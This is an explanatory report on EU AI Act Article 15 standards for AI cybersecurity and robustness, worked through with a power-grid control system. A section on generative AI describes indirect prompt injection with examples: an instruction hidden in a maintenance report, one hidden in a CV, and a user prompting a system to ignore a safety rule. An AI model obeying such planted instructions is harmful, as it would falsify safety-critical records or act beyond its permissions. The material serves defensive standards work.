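According to its scope, the draft "provides objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. These criteria may be the most valuable part of the standard for providers, because the Act contains none.

Subclause 11.9, on acceptance criteria, can hardly be longer than a few short paragraphs. In the contents list of DIN's German edition, it starts on page 40, as do the subclause before it and the first three subclauses of clause 12. That leaves too little space for pass marks on five threats across medical devices, recruitment software and power grids. More likely, the subclause requires the provider to set its own limits before testing and to justify them, much as Article 9 already does.

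Criteria can still be objective without being numerical. For example, two inspectors would judge in the same way whether a provider verifies the signature of every pre-trained component. The 25 subclauses on measures may contain many such requirements, and the clauses on required outcomes and risk acceptance may add others. But meeting a requirement like this shows only that a defence exists. To decide whether the defence is good enough, someone has to choose a number, such as the share of manipulated inputs that may fool the model, and the draft probably leaves that choice to the provider.

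### Generative AI and prompt injection

The draft goes beyond the wording of Article 15 by defining two forms of prompt injection. An injection is direct if the attacker enters the instructions, and indirect if the attacker plants them in a document or web page that the system reads later.

Suppose the grid provider adds a language model that reads maintenance reports and updates the list of lines available for use. A dishonest contractor could hide in a report an instruction to mark a damaged line as repaired. A sensible defence is to let the model propose changes but not make them, so that a successful injection produces only a false proposal. A person or a separate program then checks each proposal against the switch and sensor records before the list is changed.

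Threats to generative AI have their own subclause, 10.6, outside the grid of threats and functions. It is less than a page long and, unlike the five threats from the Act, has no separate headings for prevention, detection and so on. This looks thin for a type of attack that affects nearly any system in which a language model reads outside documents. Other parts of the draft help, because the broader definition of data poisoning covers retrieved documents and the definition of confidentiality attacks covers stolen system prompts.

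Prompt injection fits reasonably well under the Act's phrase about inputs designed to make a model err. The fit is less certain when an authorised user types the instructions, such as a control room employee who prompts the system to ignore a safety rule. That employee may not count as an unauthorised third party, which is whom Article 15(5) concerns.

### The procedure applied to the grid system

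The grid system learns how warm each power line gets under a given load from temperature sensors clamped to the lines. An attacker breaks into the server that sends software updates to the sensors and makes 40 of them report temperatures 3 degrees too low whenever a line carries more than 80% of its maximum load. This has no dramatic effect at first, but the provider retrains the model every year, and the next version underestimates how hot these lines get. On a hot afternoon the system puts too much load on them, and one sags into a tree.

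A careful provider could have anticipated this attack by following the draft's steps. Under **circumstances and assets**, it would record that the system switches lines without advance approval, that contractors maintain the sensors, and that the assets include the live sensor readings, the archive of past readings and the model.

It would then find at least two **vulnerabilities**. The retraining process accepts archived readings without checking them, which is an AI-specific weakness. The update server has poor access control, an ordinary IT weakness outside the draft's scope. The attack requires both, but a provider that relied on prEN 18282 alone might never examine the server, where the attack begins.

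The main **threat** is data poisoning. The false readings also affect the current model before any retraining, and the draft's definition covers this effect too. To estimate the **risk**, the provider considers how likely someone is to tamper with the sensors and how much harm an overheated line could do. A fire could kill people, so the provider would struggle to justify accepting this risk without further measures.

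It then selects **measures** for all five functions. To prevent the attack, the sensors accept only signed updates. To detect it, the provider calculates each line's expected temperature from the electric current, air temperature and wind, and compares it with the sensor reading. The other three functions work much as they would against false smart-meter readings, except that the provider must also repair the sensors, and the fixed rule outside the model limits the current on each line.

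The detection measure needs statistics. If calculated and measured temperatures normally differ by about 5 degrees either way, an error of 3 degrees in a single reading looks like noise. But the average of 400 readings under heavy load has a standard error of only 5/√400 = 0.25 degrees, so a constant error of 3 degrees stands out. This assumes that the ordinary errors are independent, but a faulty wind forecast would shift many readings at once, so the provider should also compare suspect lines with their neighbours.

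The fixed rule must use measured current, not the temperature sensors. Otherwise, false temperature readings would disable both the model and its safeguard.

The provider can test the system by poisoning a copy of its own data. It falsifies the readings from 1%, 2% and 5% of the sensors, retrains the model each time, and counts how many simulated switching operations overload a line. If its limit is one overload in 100,000 operations, it needs about 300,000 simulated operations without an overload to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit. It should repeat the test with an attacker who knows about the temperature comparison and tries to stay just below the alarm threshold.

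Finally, the **documentation** would contain the analysis, the test results and the reasons for the chosen limit. The instructions for use would list the alarms that suggest tampering and the steps for the grid operator to take when one goes off.

### The related international standard

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, are preparing ISO/IEC 27090, which gives organisations guidance on security threats to AI systems. The European draft adapts its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from that document but does not require anyone to follow it.

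The European draft of May 2026 cites ISO/IEC 27090 as a draft international standard ("DIS"), with a dash in place of a publication year, so the international document was still unfinished at that time. Even after publication, it would mainly serve providers under the AI Act as evidence of the state of the art.

### The enquiry and the present stage

The draft reached public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date of 27 August 2025 in the CEN-CENELEC catalogue entry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), published for people following JTC 21, reported that the Commission would assess each AI standard it had requested before that standard went to enquiry, so it should already have assessed this one. The Commission does not appear to have published its assessment of prEN 18282.

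National standards bodies set their own deadlines for comments. Germany's was 15 July, and the Lithuanian Standards Board's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 14 July for Lithuania. The Nordic standards bodies held a joint webinar on 22 June to explain the draft and how to comment on it, according to SFS Finnish Standards' *Public Enquiry Seminar* (2026).

Few comments on the draft are public, if any. The British comment page, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, shows none, and the Lithuanian page showed none while the enquiry was still open. The lack of public comments is weak evidence of how experts received the draft, since BSI also accepts comments by email and national committees can submit their own.

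By early December 2026, CEN and CENELEC had apparently not announced the result of the vote. A favourable result could lead to quick publication, because an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows an AI standard that passes its enquiry to skip the final vote. JTC 21 then deals with the comments in the next version. If the committee uses this measure for prEN 18282, the first published standard could still contain the inconsistent definitions.

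An unfavourable vote would not necessarily mean a long delay. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, failed its enquiry in January 2026 and attracted 1,288 comments. Too few countries voted in favour, and they represented too small a share of the population. JTC 21 revised the draft, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it less than six months after the enquiry closed. The Commission cited it three months later.

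The catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date for prEN 18282, which would be about the same pace. If the Commission again took three months to cite the standard, the citation would come in April 2027, less than eight months before Article 15 starts to apply to Annex III systems. According to its cover page, the draft "is not a European Standard" and may change without notice.

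## Draft and existing standards on robustness and fault tolerance

The European standard on robustness is further behind than the one on cybersecurity, whose draft has reached public enquiry. JTC 21 registered the current robustness project only in August 2026, and no draft was public that month. Meanwhile, a provider subject to Article 15(4), on errors, faults and feedback loops, can follow the procedure in a draft standard on risk management. Most of the engineering guidance is in international standards, the most important of which predates the AI Act by about 25 years.

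### How robustness became Part 5

JTC 21 originally planned one "AI trustworthiness framework" to answer five of the Commission's requests: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, an undated appeal for experts, describes the need as urgent, so JTC 21 seems to have been short of experts in these last two areas.

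The committee then split the framework, numbered prEN 18229, and put accuracy and robustness in Part 2. In February 2026, ETUC reported that the working group had reviewed the last requests for changes to Part 2 on 28 and 30 January and would soon send the final text to the Commission for assessment.

The framework's structure changed, and the Part 1 draft of May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Transparency became Part 2 and human oversight Part 3, while accuracy and robustness were missing from the main projects that Portail Qualité listed in July. They returned on 4 August as two new projects, Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness. DIN, the German standards body, gives this date on the two projects' separate pages, both titled *AI trustworthiness framework*.

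Some catalogue pages still show the old structure. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives Part 2 the title "Accuracy and robustness", next to an abstract about transparency and a draft edition dated January 2027. The title is almost certainly left over from the old structure, and the draft probably contains transparency requirements rather than robustness requirements. The page has the same work item number as DIN's original project on accuracy and robustness, so the committee probably reused that number for the transparency text. Portail Qualité, StandICT.eu and VDE, a German electrical engineering association, all call Part 2 "Transparency". The committee would also have had no reason to start a Part 5 on robustness if Part 2 still covered it.

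JTC 21 does not appear to have explained the change. It may have wanted to let the finished parts go ahead, or the Commission may have found the text on accuracy and robustness inadequate. The committee can build on a working-group text from early 2026.

Part 5 can be cited in the Official Journal before 2 December 2027, when Article 15 starts to apply to Annex III systems, only if several steps go faster than they did for earlier drafts. EN 18286, the quality management standard, took eight and a half months from the end of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, the enquiry on Part 5 would have to close by mid-March 2027. The enquiry itself takes about two months, and the risk-management draft spent about five months between its submission to the Commission and its enquiry. On the same schedule, JTC 21 would have had to send the Commission a finished Part 5 in August 2026, the month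 in which it registered the project.

Like the cybersecurity draft, Part 5 is unlikely to set pass thresholds. It belongs to the same framework as Part 4, and StandICT.eu's abstract for Part 4 describes requirements and guidance "not specific to any particular sector".

### Faults in the draft risk-management standard

CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), is the draft that comes closest to covering faults. It sets out how providers should identify what can go wrong, but because it supports Article 9 of the Act, it would not by itself give a presumption of conformity with Article 15(4). It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels.

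The analysis starts from the system's intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable misuse and its risk-related characteristics. It then distinguishes between a hazard, a risk scenario, a hazardous situation and harm. In the grid system, the hazard might be a temperature sensor that can freeze at its last value. In the risk scenario, it freezes on a mild afternoon just before a cold front arrives. The hazardous situation is a line carrying 110% of its limit above dry trees, and the harm is a fire. The distinction is useful because a provider can intervene at several points. An alarm for unchanging readings detects the frozen sensor, a fixed current limit prevents the overload, and cutting back the trees makes a fire less likely even if the other measures fail.

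The definition of foreseeable misuse covers ordinary human behaviour and interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems", and a note adds that misuse can be unintentional. The grid provider should therefore consider that control-room staff might mute an alarm after too many false warnings, or that a neighbouring operator's own AI system might move load onto a shared line at the same moment.

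After testing, the provider applies a hierarchy of risk control in the order that Article 9 of the Act already sets. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design as far as technically feasible, then adds protective measures for the remaining risks, and gives deployers information and training. A warning in the manual is therefore a poor substitute for a backup that the provider could have built. The draft also has clauses on verifying that each measure works, on whether the controls are complete, and on the overall remaining risk.

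The definition of "state of the art" affects how much a provider has to do. A note describes it as generally accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research. A provider can cite this note to justify not using a verification method that works only on small laboratory models, but the note would be a weak justification for ignoring established safety engineering.

The European drafts are not yet consistent with one another. The risk-management draft and Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework each make the other compulsory, but the risk-management draft cites Part 1 under its old title, as though it still covered transparency and human oversight. Neither has a normative reference to a part on robustness. The risk-management draft also excludes risks to organisations, which the cybersecurity draft includes, so a provider who uses the results of one in the other has to work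 out which losses count.

JTC 21 could still fix this. In Germany, comments on the bilingual edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), closed only on 11 November 2026.

### Testing neural networks

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of international documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks, the type of model behind most modern AI. It distinguishes statistical, formal and empirical methods.

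A statistical method measures how often the model fails across many inputs. The grid provider could take sensor readings from 10,000 past hours, add realistic noise, and count how often the noise makes the system's switching decision worse. This estimates the failure rate under conditions like those in the test, but it can miss a rare combination of readings that causes a large error.

A formal method proves a property for every input within a defined range. A typical robustness property is:

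for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*: |*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ *δ*

Here *x* is a set of sensor readings, *f* is the forecasting model, *ε* is the largest measurement error considered and *δ* is the largest acceptable change in the forecast. One way to prove such a property is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If one unit computes 3*a* − 2*b*, where *a* lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and *b* between 0.4 and 0.6, its result must lie between 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 = 1.5 and 3 × 1.1 − 2 × 0.4 = 2.5. The software passes this range to the next layer and continues to the output. Because the method ignores how the values depend on each other, the ranges tend to become too wide, and the proof can fail for a large network that is in fact robust. A successful proof also covers only errors up to the chosen *ε*, and a broken sensor that reports zero degrees in July is probably far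 outside that limit.

Empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement. The provider could run the system for a winter in a real control room without connecting it to the switches, and have engineers review what it would have done. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, but if the winter is mild, the trial will test the system on few dangerous evenings.

The series concerns neural networks, but many load forecasts use other kinds of model, such as large collections of decision trees. Its tests are also limited to the model, so they do not cover a crashed server or a jammed switch.

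Its status in Europe varies by part. Part 1, an overview, became a European technical report in December 2023 as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Part 2, on formal methods, has been an international standard since 2023. A project to adopt it as a European standard seems to have stalled, since CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, a catalogue record from late 2024, shows no step after January 2023. Part 3, on statistical methods, was an international draft with a ballot open until 27 April 2026, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists no European committee for it. In July, Portail Qualité listed the whole series as published. That was correct for the first two parts but seems unlikely for Part 3, given how recently its ballot had closed.

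### Functional safety and AI

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the field concerned with electronic systems that people rely on to prevent accidents, such as emergency stops and protection relays. The first parts appeared in 1998, and Europe adopted the 2010 edition as EN 61508. The standard is not cited under the AI Act.

The standard assigns safety functions to four safety integrity levels. If a function is needed no more than once a year, level 1 allows it to fail between one in 10 and one in 100 of the times it is needed, and level 4 between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. These limits work well for random hardware failures, such as a worn relay contact. For systematic failures, such as a programming error, the standard relies mainly on strict methods of specification, design and review.

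A trained model's errors are systematic, because a fixed model usually makes the same error whenever it gets the same input. But the usual remedies for systematic errors are poorly suited to trained models. A reviewer cannot check a model's millions of parameters against a specification, because nobody wrote one for each parameter. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence for fault correction at safety integrity levels 2 to 4.

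ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, describes three ways to combine the two. An AI model can be part of the safety function, a conventional safety function can guard equipment that an AI system controls, or engineers can use AI to develop a safety function. The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They are not sufficient for Class II, but additional methods can fill the gap. No adequate methods are known for Class III.

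The easiest option for the grid provider is to use a conventional device to protect against the AI's mistakes. If the AI itself has to prevent overloads, the provider needs evidence that the model almost never fails. If an independent device limits the current, the provider mostly needs evidence that this device works, and engineers know how to assess such simple devices. The AI's error rate still matters because the device has to work each time the AI makes a mistake. A device that fails once in 1,000 demands is not very reassuring if the AI's mistakes trigger it every day. Relays also cannot prevent every harm from bad switching.

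As a technical report, the document cannot impose requirements. Its planned successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will be able to because it will be a technical specification, which still ranks below a full standard. In July 2026, Portail Qualité listed the series as under development and included neither the report nor the series among the main European documents. That list names only five of the 18 documents JTC 21 had published, so the report's absence is weak evidence that Europe has not adopted it. None of the documents in the table gives a presumption of conformity with Article 15(4).

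| Document | Subject | Latest known stage | European adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project registered, August 2026 | European project |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, enquiry in 2026 | European project |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Neural networks, overview | Published 2021 | Technical report, 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Neural networks, formal methods | Published 2023 | Project apparently stalled |
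| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Neural networks, statistical methods | Draft, ballot until April 2026 | No sign of a project |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety and AI | Published 2024 | No sign of adoption |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469 | Under development, July 2026 | No sign of adoption |
| IEC 61508 | Functional safety in general | Edition of 2010 | EN 61508 |

### What a second unit adds

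Article 15(4) of the AI Act names redundancy as one way to achieve robustness. Redundancy is less useful when the backup and the original can fail from the same cause, a problem engineers call common-cause failure. IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating the rate of such failures.

Suppose each of two parallel units fails with probability *q*, and the system fails only if both do. A share *β* of each unit's failures has a cause that hits both units, such as a flood in the server room. The rest are independent. Both units then fail with probability:

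*P* = *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)²

The first term is the shared failure. The second is the chance that both units happen to fail separately. (The formula ignores a tiny overlap between the two.) With *q* = 0.01, the results are:

| *β* | *P* | Improvement over one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 100 times |
| 0.1 | about 0.0011 | 9 times |
| 0.6 | about 0.006 | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 0.01 | None |

If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, at least nine-tenths of the benefit of redundancy is lost. Adding a third unit barely helps when the same cause hits all three. At *β* = 0.1, it lowers *P* only from about 0.0011 to 0.0010. For sensors, the method in IEC 61508 typically starts from a *β* between 1% and 10%, depending on how well the designer has separated them.

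*β* is 1 for the forecasting errors of two copies of one model (the bottom row of the table). Suppose a server crashes 1% of the time and its model makes a dangerous error 1% of the time. A single server then fails in about 2% of cases. Adding a second server with the same model lowers failures from crashes to 0.01% but leaves model errors at 1%, so the pair still fails in about 1% of cases. A provider who reported only the crash figure could make this look like a hundredfold improvement.

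Using two different models should help, but perhaps less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guesses among three wrong options would match only a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but large and accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, after correcting for the agreement that high accuracy alone would produce.

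The 60% is the share of joint errors in which the models' answers match. It is not a value of *β*, which concerns how often both models fail. An alarm based on disagreement would have missed 60% of the joint errors on that leaderboard. Exam questions are also very different from electricity demand, so the grid provider should measure its own models.

Suppose the provider tests two forecasting models on 20,000 past hours, and each dangerously underestimates demand in 200 of them, or 1%. If the errors were independent, both models would fail in the same hour about twice. If they both fail in 90 of the hours, *P* is 0.0045 and *β* is about 0.45. This would be unsurprising, because both models were trained on data from the same meters and use the same weather forecast. The provider should also check how many separate cold spells the 90 hours come from, since 90 hours from three cold spells are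 much weaker evidence than 90 hours from many.

Even when only one model is wrong, a disagreement does not show which one. The grid system can act on the higher forecast, which protects the lines but causes some unnecessary switching, but a recruitment system has no equally obvious cautious option.

### Fallback and monitoring

A better backup for the grid system is a controller that works differently. For example, if the measured current on a line exceeds 90% of the limit, the backup moves load according to a switching plan that engineers approved in advance. It uses no forecast, so a forecasting error cannot affect it. It wastes some capacity, but an engineer can check every rule. The two controllers still share the switches and possibly the communication lines, and if they also share sensors, one false reading can cause both to fail. The backup therefore needs its own current measurements.

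A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the AI system while it operates and determines when to switch to the fallback. It can look for readings that contradict each other or lie outside the range in the training data, and it can calculate the power flow on every line before a switching command is sent. It can also compare the forecast with actual demand afterwards, which is too late to stop a bad decision but can show whether the model is getting worse.

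False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. A system that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day, so a false alarm rate of 0.5% would interrupt the AI about ten times a week. Control room staff may soon stop taking the alarms seriously. The provider also needs a rule for returning control to the AI, for instance after 30 minutes without an alarm. Otherwise the two controllers could keep taking over from each other and reversing each other's switching. The logging draft covers events that help to analyse hazardous situations, so the provider should expect to record every handover.

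### When stopping is dangerous

Freezing the grid system's switches is safe only if staff can respond before a line overloads. Suppose the forecasting server fails on a January evening, when a line is at 94% of its limit and its load is rising by one percentage point every two minutes. With the switches frozen, the line reaches its limit in 12 minutes. If the control room needs five minutes to understand the problem and ten to plan and carry out a switching operation, it acts three minutes too late. If the line were at 80% of its limit, staff would have 40 minutes, and freezing the switches would be safe.

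The provider can turn this into a rule. The system may freeze the switches if the time left is more than twice the control room's response time, here 30 minutes. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over at once. If the fallback finds no safe way to move the load, the last resort is to disconnect a small district without hospitals that the operator chose beforehand. This harms customers, but a short, planned outage is better than a fire or an uncontrolled blackout. The provider can test the rule by cutting off the server in a simulation at many load levels and by timing staff in drills.

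The European draft most relevant to this problem is Part 3 of the trustworthiness framework, on human oversight. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes subclauses on reaction time, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and moving the system to a safe state. The German comment period for this draft closed on 7 October 2026. If Part 5 treats fail-safe plans separately, JTC 21 will have to ensure that the two parts agree on when a human is a realistic backup.

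### Controlling feedback loops

Training the grid model on customers' consumption removes the most direct feedback loop, in which moving load from line A to line B hides the risk on line A. But the operator's investments can create another loop. If the records show line B carrying more load each winter, the operator may strengthen line B instead of line A, which needed the upgrade. The next model is then even more likely to move load to line B.

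One way to detect this is to let the fallback controller run the grid on a few randomly chosen evenings when demand is low. The records from those evenings show how the lines behave without the AI's decisions. Such an experiment would be too risky at peak load, so the provider has to simulate the peaks.

The provider can also keep a fixed set of difficult evenings from before the system's installation and test every retrained model on it. If a new version handles those evenings worse than its predecessor, the provider does not release it. The set becomes less representative as the grid changes, for example when most households get electric cars, so the provider has to add simulated evenings that are not drawn from records the system has shaped.

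## Security guidance from ETSI, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre

JTC 21's standards on faults and attacks are unfinished, but ETSI published a European standard on AI security, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), in December 2025. It is free to download. Following it does not give a provider a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and neither does following the reports of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, or the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. A provider can still cite all these documents as evidence of the state of the art.

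### From a British code to a European standard

The ETSI standard began as British policy. Scott Cadzow, who chairs ETSI's committee on AI security, says in *Polish presidency AI workshop* that the standard's forerunner, TS 104 223, was based on the UK government's public consultation on a code of practice for AI security. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* names the British and American cybersecurity agencies' guidelines on secure AI development as a second source.

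ETSI published TS 104 223 as a technical specification in April 2025. It then put the text through the approval procedure for European standards, which includes a national vote, from 8 September to 8 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported 13 principles and 72 trackable items in the specification, and the European standard kept that structure, with 13 principles and 72 provisions. They cover five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life.

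The standard assigns duties by role. A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants, for example, is the "developer" and usually the provider under the AI Act. An employer that runs the tool is the "system operator" and normally the Act's deployer, though it can become a provider if it changes the system. A job portal that controls the CVs is a "data custodian", and the recruiter who reads the rankings is an "end-user".

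The applicants fit none of these roles. The standard has a fifth group, "affected entities", but defines it as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or their decisions, which excludes a rejected applicant. This is probably a drafting error, but it makes the standard awkward to use alongside a law that protects such people.

### What the standard requires and what it recommends

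ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations in its documents. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should".

| Phase | Principle | Mainly for | With "shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Developers, operators, data custodians | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security | Developers, operators | 8 | 1 |
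| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, data custodians | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, data custodians | 6 | 0 |
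| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users | Mostly operators | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | Developers, operators | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, operators | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Developers, operators | 2 | 0 |

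The standard is strict about preparation and the supply chain and lenient about testing, human oversight and monitoring. Developers must keep an audit trail, separate their development environment from other systems, and publish cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of the model components they pass on. Operators must adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI and tell users before updating a model. Data custodians must check that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data.

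Developers must also test a system's security before release, and operators must test it again before deployment. The standard recommends, but does not require, running new security tests after a major update and using independent testers. Operators must log what the system and its users do, but the standard only recommends analysing the logs, so an operator could conform without anyone reading them.

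One provision covers much of Article 15 by requiring developers and operators to ensure that the system can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. The requirement has no qualifier such as the Act's "as resilient as possible", but it also gives no test for compliance. For faults, the standard also requires a recovery plan and recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state". It requires new checks on data when a system keeps learning, but does not specifically address feedback loops, and it sets no requirements for declaring accuracy.

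The introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks specific to AI, but no provision mentions it by name. The most useful provision against it limits the AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs. If the ranking tool can read CVs but cannot send emails, an instruction hidden in a CV cannot make it email an applicant a job offer.

### Two provisions in detail

**Provision 5.2.2-2** requires a developer that offers customers or collaborators an interface through which outside software can query a model to apply controls that mitigate attacks through that interface. The standard's example is a limit on how often someone can query the model.

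Suppose a rival wants to copy the ranking tool and needs a million scored CVs to train its imitation. If each account can submit 5,000 CVs a day, collecting the scores through one account takes 200 days, which gives the developer time to notice. With 50 accounts it takes four days. A limit per account works only if accounts are hard to open or the developer also looks for suspicious patterns across accounts.

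The same limit hardly affects evasion, because an applicant with access to an account might need only 200 queries to discover which phrases raise a score. A better control is to return one of four broad grades instead of an exact score, so that most small changes to a CV have no visible effect. The provision is relevant to confidentiality attacks and adversarial examples under Article 15(5), but it does not specify how much mitigation is enough, so an assessor can confirm that a limit exists but has no basis for deciding whether 5,000 is too high.

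**Provision 5.2.4-2** covers training data from public sources, which someone may have poisoned. ETSI assumes that developers will usually discover the poisoning after training, if at all. They must therefore document where the data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. A linked recommendation is to record at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection.

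Suppose the company trained its tool on 300,000 public CVs from 40 websites. Two years later, one of the sites announces that an intruder edited its profiles between 3 and 17 March to associate a private college with successful careers. If the company recorded when it collected each profile, it can find the 2,100 it took from that site in that fortnight, remove them and retrain. Recording only the site's name would have met the compulsory part, but the company would then have to treat every profile from the site as suspect.

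Even a full record, with an address and a date for each page, does not show what the page contained when the developer copied it. Storing a hash of each page would let the developer compare its copy with a clean version, but the standard requires hashes only for model components. The provision helps detect and resolve data poisoning but does little to prevent it.

### How it differs from prEN 18282

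A provider could sensibly use both prEN 18282 and EN 304 223, because they overlap less than their titles suggest. JTC 21 wrote prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard, around the five threats in Article 15(5). EN 304 223 is a baseline for AI systems in general, including generative ones, and excludes only systems that academics build purely for research. It also covers ordinary IT security, such as access control, patches and a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities, which prEN 18282 leaves to other standards.

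EN 304 223 and the AI Act also treat risk differently. Under EN 304 223, operators choose their controls based on considerations that include cost and "corporate risk tolerance". An employer with a high tolerance for errors that hurt applicants could conform to the standard, but the AI Act requires measures appropriate to the risks to people, regardless of the company's own risk tolerance.

The legal effect differs because the Commission sent its request for standards to CEN and CENELEC. ETSI (2025) acknowledged, in a report mapping its work to the AI Act, that its AI security committee had started no project in response to that request. The Estonian catalogue entry for EN 304 223, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), accordingly lists no related directive or regulation. The entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* lists the AI Act, with the remark "Not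 Harmonized".

Two official-looking details could mislead a provider into thinking that ETSI's documents give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw conflicting national standards, but that deadline is a rule of the standards system and creates no such presumption. A commercial catalogue gives the stage of the forerunner, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as "Citation in the OJ (auto-insert)", which looks like a default database entry. ETSI did not write that specification for the Commission's request, so a citation could not have given it the presumption.

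ETSI's mapping report suggests that its committee's documents "may" meet Article 15. That seems too optimistic for EN 304 223 alone, given what it leaves out on accuracy and feedback loops, but the standard could still form a good part of a provider's technical documentation. ETSI has planned a companion specification, TS 104 216, for assessing conformity with EN 304 223. In January 2026, techUK described the specification as still in development.

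ETSI (2026) argues that one-off audits no longer suffice for systems that change through updates and retraining, so TS 104 008 sets out a method for automated, continuous conformity assessment. This could help providers with their monitoring duties after sale. ETSI also plans a report applying EN 304 223 to generative AI, but its announced topics are deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright (ETSI, 2026), so prompt injection may again receive little coverage.

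### Advice from 2019 to 2024

Much of Article 15 goes back to the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), written by 52 experts appointed by the Commission. After consulting the public on a draft, they settled on seven requirements. The one on "technical robustness and safety" has four parts: resilience to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, and reliability with reproducibility. On accuracy, the experts wanted systems to indicate how likely errors are when errors are unavoidable.

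Lawmakers turned the first three parts into legal duties, although they made fallback plans optional. Article 15 requires consistent performance but not reproducibility, which means that a system behaves the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so an inspector who repeats a provider's test may get a different result.

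ENISA's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) drew on an expert working group to map the assets of AI systems and the threats to them, according to StandICT.eu. It mainly recommended establishing what needs protection before choosing controls. Digital Watch's *ENISA publishes report on AI cybersecurity challenges* says it also called for shared models and taxonomies of threats, because many parties contribute to one AI system.

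ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) reviews the research literature and matches threats such as poisoning and evasion with security controls. It also distinguishes three subjects that people still confuse: the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and the use of AI for attacks. Article 15 concerns the first.

In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, written for ENISA, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) compared existing and planned standards with the needs of AI security. They concluded that general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 partly meet these needs, because AI is software, but that users need guidance on applying them to AI. They found gaps in tracing the origin of data and components, in metrics for robustness, and in the competence of conformity assessors. They also warned against drafting security and trustworthiness standards separately. Human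 oversight, for instance, can reveal an attack as well as an ordinary malfunction. Digital Watch's *ENISA explores cybersecurity of AI and standardisation* lists standardised terminology among the report's recommendations.

ENISA published its *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* in June 2023. ENISA surveyed national authorities and arranged good practice in three layers: general cybersecurity, AI-specific measures and sector-specific measures. ENISA notes that an organisation in the energy sector has to consider the particular use of AI, such as monitoring smart meters, to deal with threats realistically. EN 304 223 lists this framework as a reference for four of its 13 principles.

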